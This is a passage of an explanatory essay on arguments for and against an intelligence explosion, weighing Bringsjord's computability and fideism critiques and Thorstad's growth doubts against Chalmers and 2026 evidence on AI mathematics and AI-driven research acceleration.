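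Chalmers had made a related point in 2010, in answer to Lucas, Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He argued that the idea of a singularity doesn't require AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Penrose, for example, believes the brain uses non-algorithmic quantum processes, but he still regards it as a mechanical system, so his view gives no reason to think people couldn't build another one. Bringsjord said in 2022 that an AI is ultimately a computing machine. If he means this as a definition, an artificial brain that used Penrose's processes wouldn't count as AI for him, but it could still start the explosion that Chalmers describes.

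Bringsjord can avoid this objection because he is not a materialist. He sides with Descartes and with Gödel, who in Bringsjord's account thought that the brain is probably a finite digital computer but that a person is not identical with a brain. If the super-Turing part of a mind is non-physical, engineers may have nothing to copy. Chalmers's fourth reply covers only natural systems, and in 2010 he called this kind of dualism perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance to his first premise. He saw little evidence for it but did not consider the matter settled, and he added that it might be possible to emulate or create even non-physical processes. With this defence, the secondary argument depends mainly on a disputed view about the soul or mind rather than on computability theory.

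### A ceiling above the human level

Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, also argues that minds can surpass classical Turing machines, but draws a different conclusion. He models cognitive systems as interactive systems that evolve over time. These systems form an infinite hierarchy, which includes systems at the human level and above it. He places the upper limit of human-level intelligence at the class Σ₂. A typical Σ₂ question is whether a given program runs forever on some input. This is harder than the halting problem, which concerns one input at a time.

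Some problems in this class grow in difficulty faster than any computable function, so Wiedermann argues that even exponential growth in computing power would not be enough to reach superintelligence. He places the limit on AI above human level, while Bringsjord, in his secondary argument, places it below. But Wiedermann ranks intelligence by computational class, as Bringsjord does in his main argument. Chalmers's first reply, that systems in the same class can differ in intelligence, therefore applies to Wiedermann too.

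## Whether belief in the singularity rests on evidence

Bringsjord's computability arguments concern whether a singularity can happen. In the companion chapter in Eden and colleagues' book, he, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello ask whether anyone is entitled to believe that one will. They conclude that believers are fideists, people who believe something without adequate evidence. They say this does not make the belief false, and that they have friends who hold religious beliefs, possibly true ones, in the same way. But they doubt that anyone should take fideists seriously in science and engineering.

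### Three standards for belief

The chapter is about events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time, and its main examples are Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. The authors put the singularity in the same category because it would change how rational people live, involves beings that nobody has seen, and lies beyond the immediate future. They do not suggest that it would be supernatural. They examine the prediction that machines vastly more intelligent than humans will arrive in less than a century.

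They grade the evidence on a nine-point scale borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A proposition at the midpoint is "counterbalanced", and a rational person would not bet on it either way. The four grades above the midpoint are "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain", and there are four matching grades below. For example, it is evident that there is a cup in front of you when you can see it clearly, and certain that 1 = 1.

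Bringsjord recognises three positions on believing in an event such as the singularity. Rationalists require a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable. Empiricists require direct perception of the event or being, perhaps with some deduction added. Fideists believe with little or no evidence, so every argument they could give has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse. One such premise is enough to weaken the whole argument because, on his rule, an argument is only as strong as its weakest link.

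Nobody has perceived a superintelligence, so believers in the singularity have to be rationalists, relying on argument rather than perception. Bringsjord and his co-authors accept that Chalmers's argument is valid but dispute its premises. They hold that the premises can't be certain, evident or beyond reasonable doubt while humans might be super-Turing. They argue that the premises aren't even probable, because AI is over two thousand years old, if one counts from Aristotle's logic, and when they wrote it still could not program as well as a mediocre novice. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument", and add their demand that believers say which functions separate AI+ from human intelligence.

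### Whether the standards fit a forecast

The weakest form of rationalism excludes very little, because any forecast from experience becomes a valid deduction if one adds the premise that the pattern will probably continue. So the dispute is about whether Chalmers's premises are probable, and calling his supporters fideists doesn't help settle that. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* objected to the label because fideists think they don't need evidence. Most believers in the singularity think they need it and have it, so they aren't fideists even if they are wrong about the evidence.

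The weakest-link rule can also overstate the strength of an argument with several steps. Suppose AI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving, AI+ has the same chance of following AI, and AI++ has the same chance of following AI+. Under the rule, the argument is as strong as its weakest premise, so its conclusion is probable. But the chance of completing all three steps is only about 34 per cent. Someone with these estimates shouldn't believe that AI++ will arrive this way, but would have good reason to prepare for it.

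Chalmers's position is closer to that person's than to the belief that the chapter criticises. His conclusion is conditional on the absence of defeaters, and it allows centuries for the singularity to happen. The chapter mentions this longer time limit but sets it aside as too long to count as the foreseeable future. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers also answered critics who thought that nuclear war, the environment or dependence on the internet deserved the attention instead. He wrote that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it. The chapter has a footnote on Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because so much is at stake. Chalmers also appeals to the stakes, but to justify research, which doesn't require believing that the singularity will happen.

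Vernor Vinge made a similar point in his comment on the chapter. He wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. Scientists combine reasoning with experiments designed to disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible, but they can rarely do this for future technology. Planners instead consider several scenarios and decide which risks, symptoms and benchmarks to watch for, then use what they see to support further plans. Vinge didn't mind if some of the people involved were fideists. He thought that if entrepreneurs had no faith, there would be fewer failures, but many good inventions would come later or not at all.

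### The tests that the sceptics named

Bringsjord and his co-authors did name some benchmarks, but as evidence that human-level AI was not coming. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a 2011 abstract for the chapter, Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote that "a sharp toddler of today makes a mockery of any computing machine" that attempts natural language. That was fair at the time, but it was weak evidence against Chalmers. As he replied to another sceptic, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, the distance between existing AI and human-level AI can cast doubt on forecasts of years or perhaps decades, but it casts little doubt on forecasts of centuries.

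In the 2022 Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord gave more specific examples. He said that a machine could not instantly turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism. He also gave it "no chance" of solving this arithmetic puzzle: if Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number, and why? (The seventh prime is 17, so they need nine.) Ordinary chatbots now do both. Bringsjord also holds that computers understand nothing they write, but Chalmers's first premise concerns behaviour, so it doesn't require understanding.

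The chapter's own test was whether a machine could take the standard mathematical definition of an arbitrary function on the whole numbers and write a program to compute it. According to the chapter, no machine could do this in 2012, even for functions as simple as those in introductory classes. Vinge replied that it sounded feasible with the computers of the day, at least at a level competitive with people.

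Taken literally, the test is impossible for any Turing-level machine, because some definable functions are not computable. Restricting it to computable functions doesn't help. For any program *p*, we can define a function whose value is always 1 if *p* halts and always 0 if it doesn't. Either way the function is constant, so a one-line program computes it. But a machine that always found the right one-line program would solve the halting problem. A fair test has to use the kind of function that a student or a professional could handle.

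AI systems passed that version some time ago and now do much longer programming jobs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

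### Mathematics alongside people

AI has also met Bringsjord's 2022 challenge to contribute to mathematics alongside people. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company said this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

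In October OpenAI released 372 more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model had attempted about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as full solutions and 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. Forty-two per cent had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. The average result took about three hours of computing. According to OpenAI, almost all the results came from one agent given one prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026).

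The example that best fits Bringsjord's wording is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November by Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and had help from the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

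Bringsjord could say that solving problems isn't creative. He proposed the Lovelace test with Bello and David Ferrucci. A machine passes if it makes something remarkable that earlier work did not anticipate, and if its designers can't explain how it did so. In the interview, he predicted that no AI would pass with a full-length novel or with work at the frontier of the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic.

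Mathematicians have since described some of the October results in terms that fit the first half of the test. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". He also recognised in both a technique from his own work, which the model had applied to two very different problems, so a strict judge might say that earlier work anticipated part of them. A stronger case is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

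The second half of the test is harder to judge. Bringsjord says that engineers know what is inside a machine-learning system because they chose the data and set up the learning. Those choices explain how they trained the model, but not how it found a particular proof. If knowing the training method counts as an explanation, no trained system can pass the test, whatever it produces.

### Why the theorem survives

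All of these systems run on ordinary hardware, so they are in M2, and none of their results conflicts with computability theory. Given unlimited time, an ordinary program could find any proof from a fixed list of axioms by checking every candidate, but the search could easily outlast the universe. The 2026 systems found proofs in hours, which is a huge practical improvement, but they are still in M2 and still can't solve the halting problem.

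This supports Chalmers's reply that systems in the same class can differ greatly in intelligence. The computers that could not match a novice programmer in 2012 and the systems that now settle famous conjectures are both in M2. This doesn't show that human minds are also in M2, since a super-Turing mind could still be worse than a computer at finding proofs. But it removes the evidence Bringsjord and his co-authors gave that human-level AI is improbable, apart from their general point that the field is old.

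An intelligence explosion also requires machines that are good at designing better machines. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not make the next model more capable. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some uses to follow as mathematicians absorb the ideas.

### Whether AI is improving AI

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI doing AI research, and found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted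 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other tests found weaknesses that matter for research. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In the November round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

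METR's November tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article gives a likely reason why models do better at mathematics and coding. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train models by rewarding success. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

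### Thorstad's doubts about growth

These weaknesses matter to David Thorstad's objection, which differs in kind from Bringsjord's. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow quickly for long enough to leave humans as far behind as humans have left mice. He thinks such an ambitious claim needs very strong evidence, and he warns against assuming that a steep growth curve will continue. For example, a well-known 1960 model of population growth implied an infinite population by 2026.

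One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity in chip-making fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chip-makers kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject, whoever studies it.

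He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Poor judgement about what to investigate could be such a bottleneck, as could the time needed to build chip factories and power stations.

Thorstad argues that Chalmers's proportionality thesis has very little support. Chalmers suggested that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design, since Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and still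 unable to design a computer.

The 2026 evidence counts against one part of Thorstad's case. He wrote that exponential increases in computing power had brought at best linear gains in performance, and he invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, is a candidate, since Kinniment and colleagues find that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Thorstad could answer that task length doesn't measure intelligence, or that the trend won't last.

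METR's finding of no strong diminishing returns is less of a problem for him. He allows that research can go a little way beyond current knowledge without slowing down, and doubling the pace over about a year is a small part of the growth an explosion would need. If the pace keeps rising over many generations of models, his position will become hard to defend. If it levels off, Chalmers's third premise will become doubtful. Neither result would affect Bringsjord's theorem.

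Chalmers still thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion "holds up pretty well", as he writes in a note on his web page *papers on AI and computation*. The note is undated and gives no reasons, so it isn't an answer to Thorstad.
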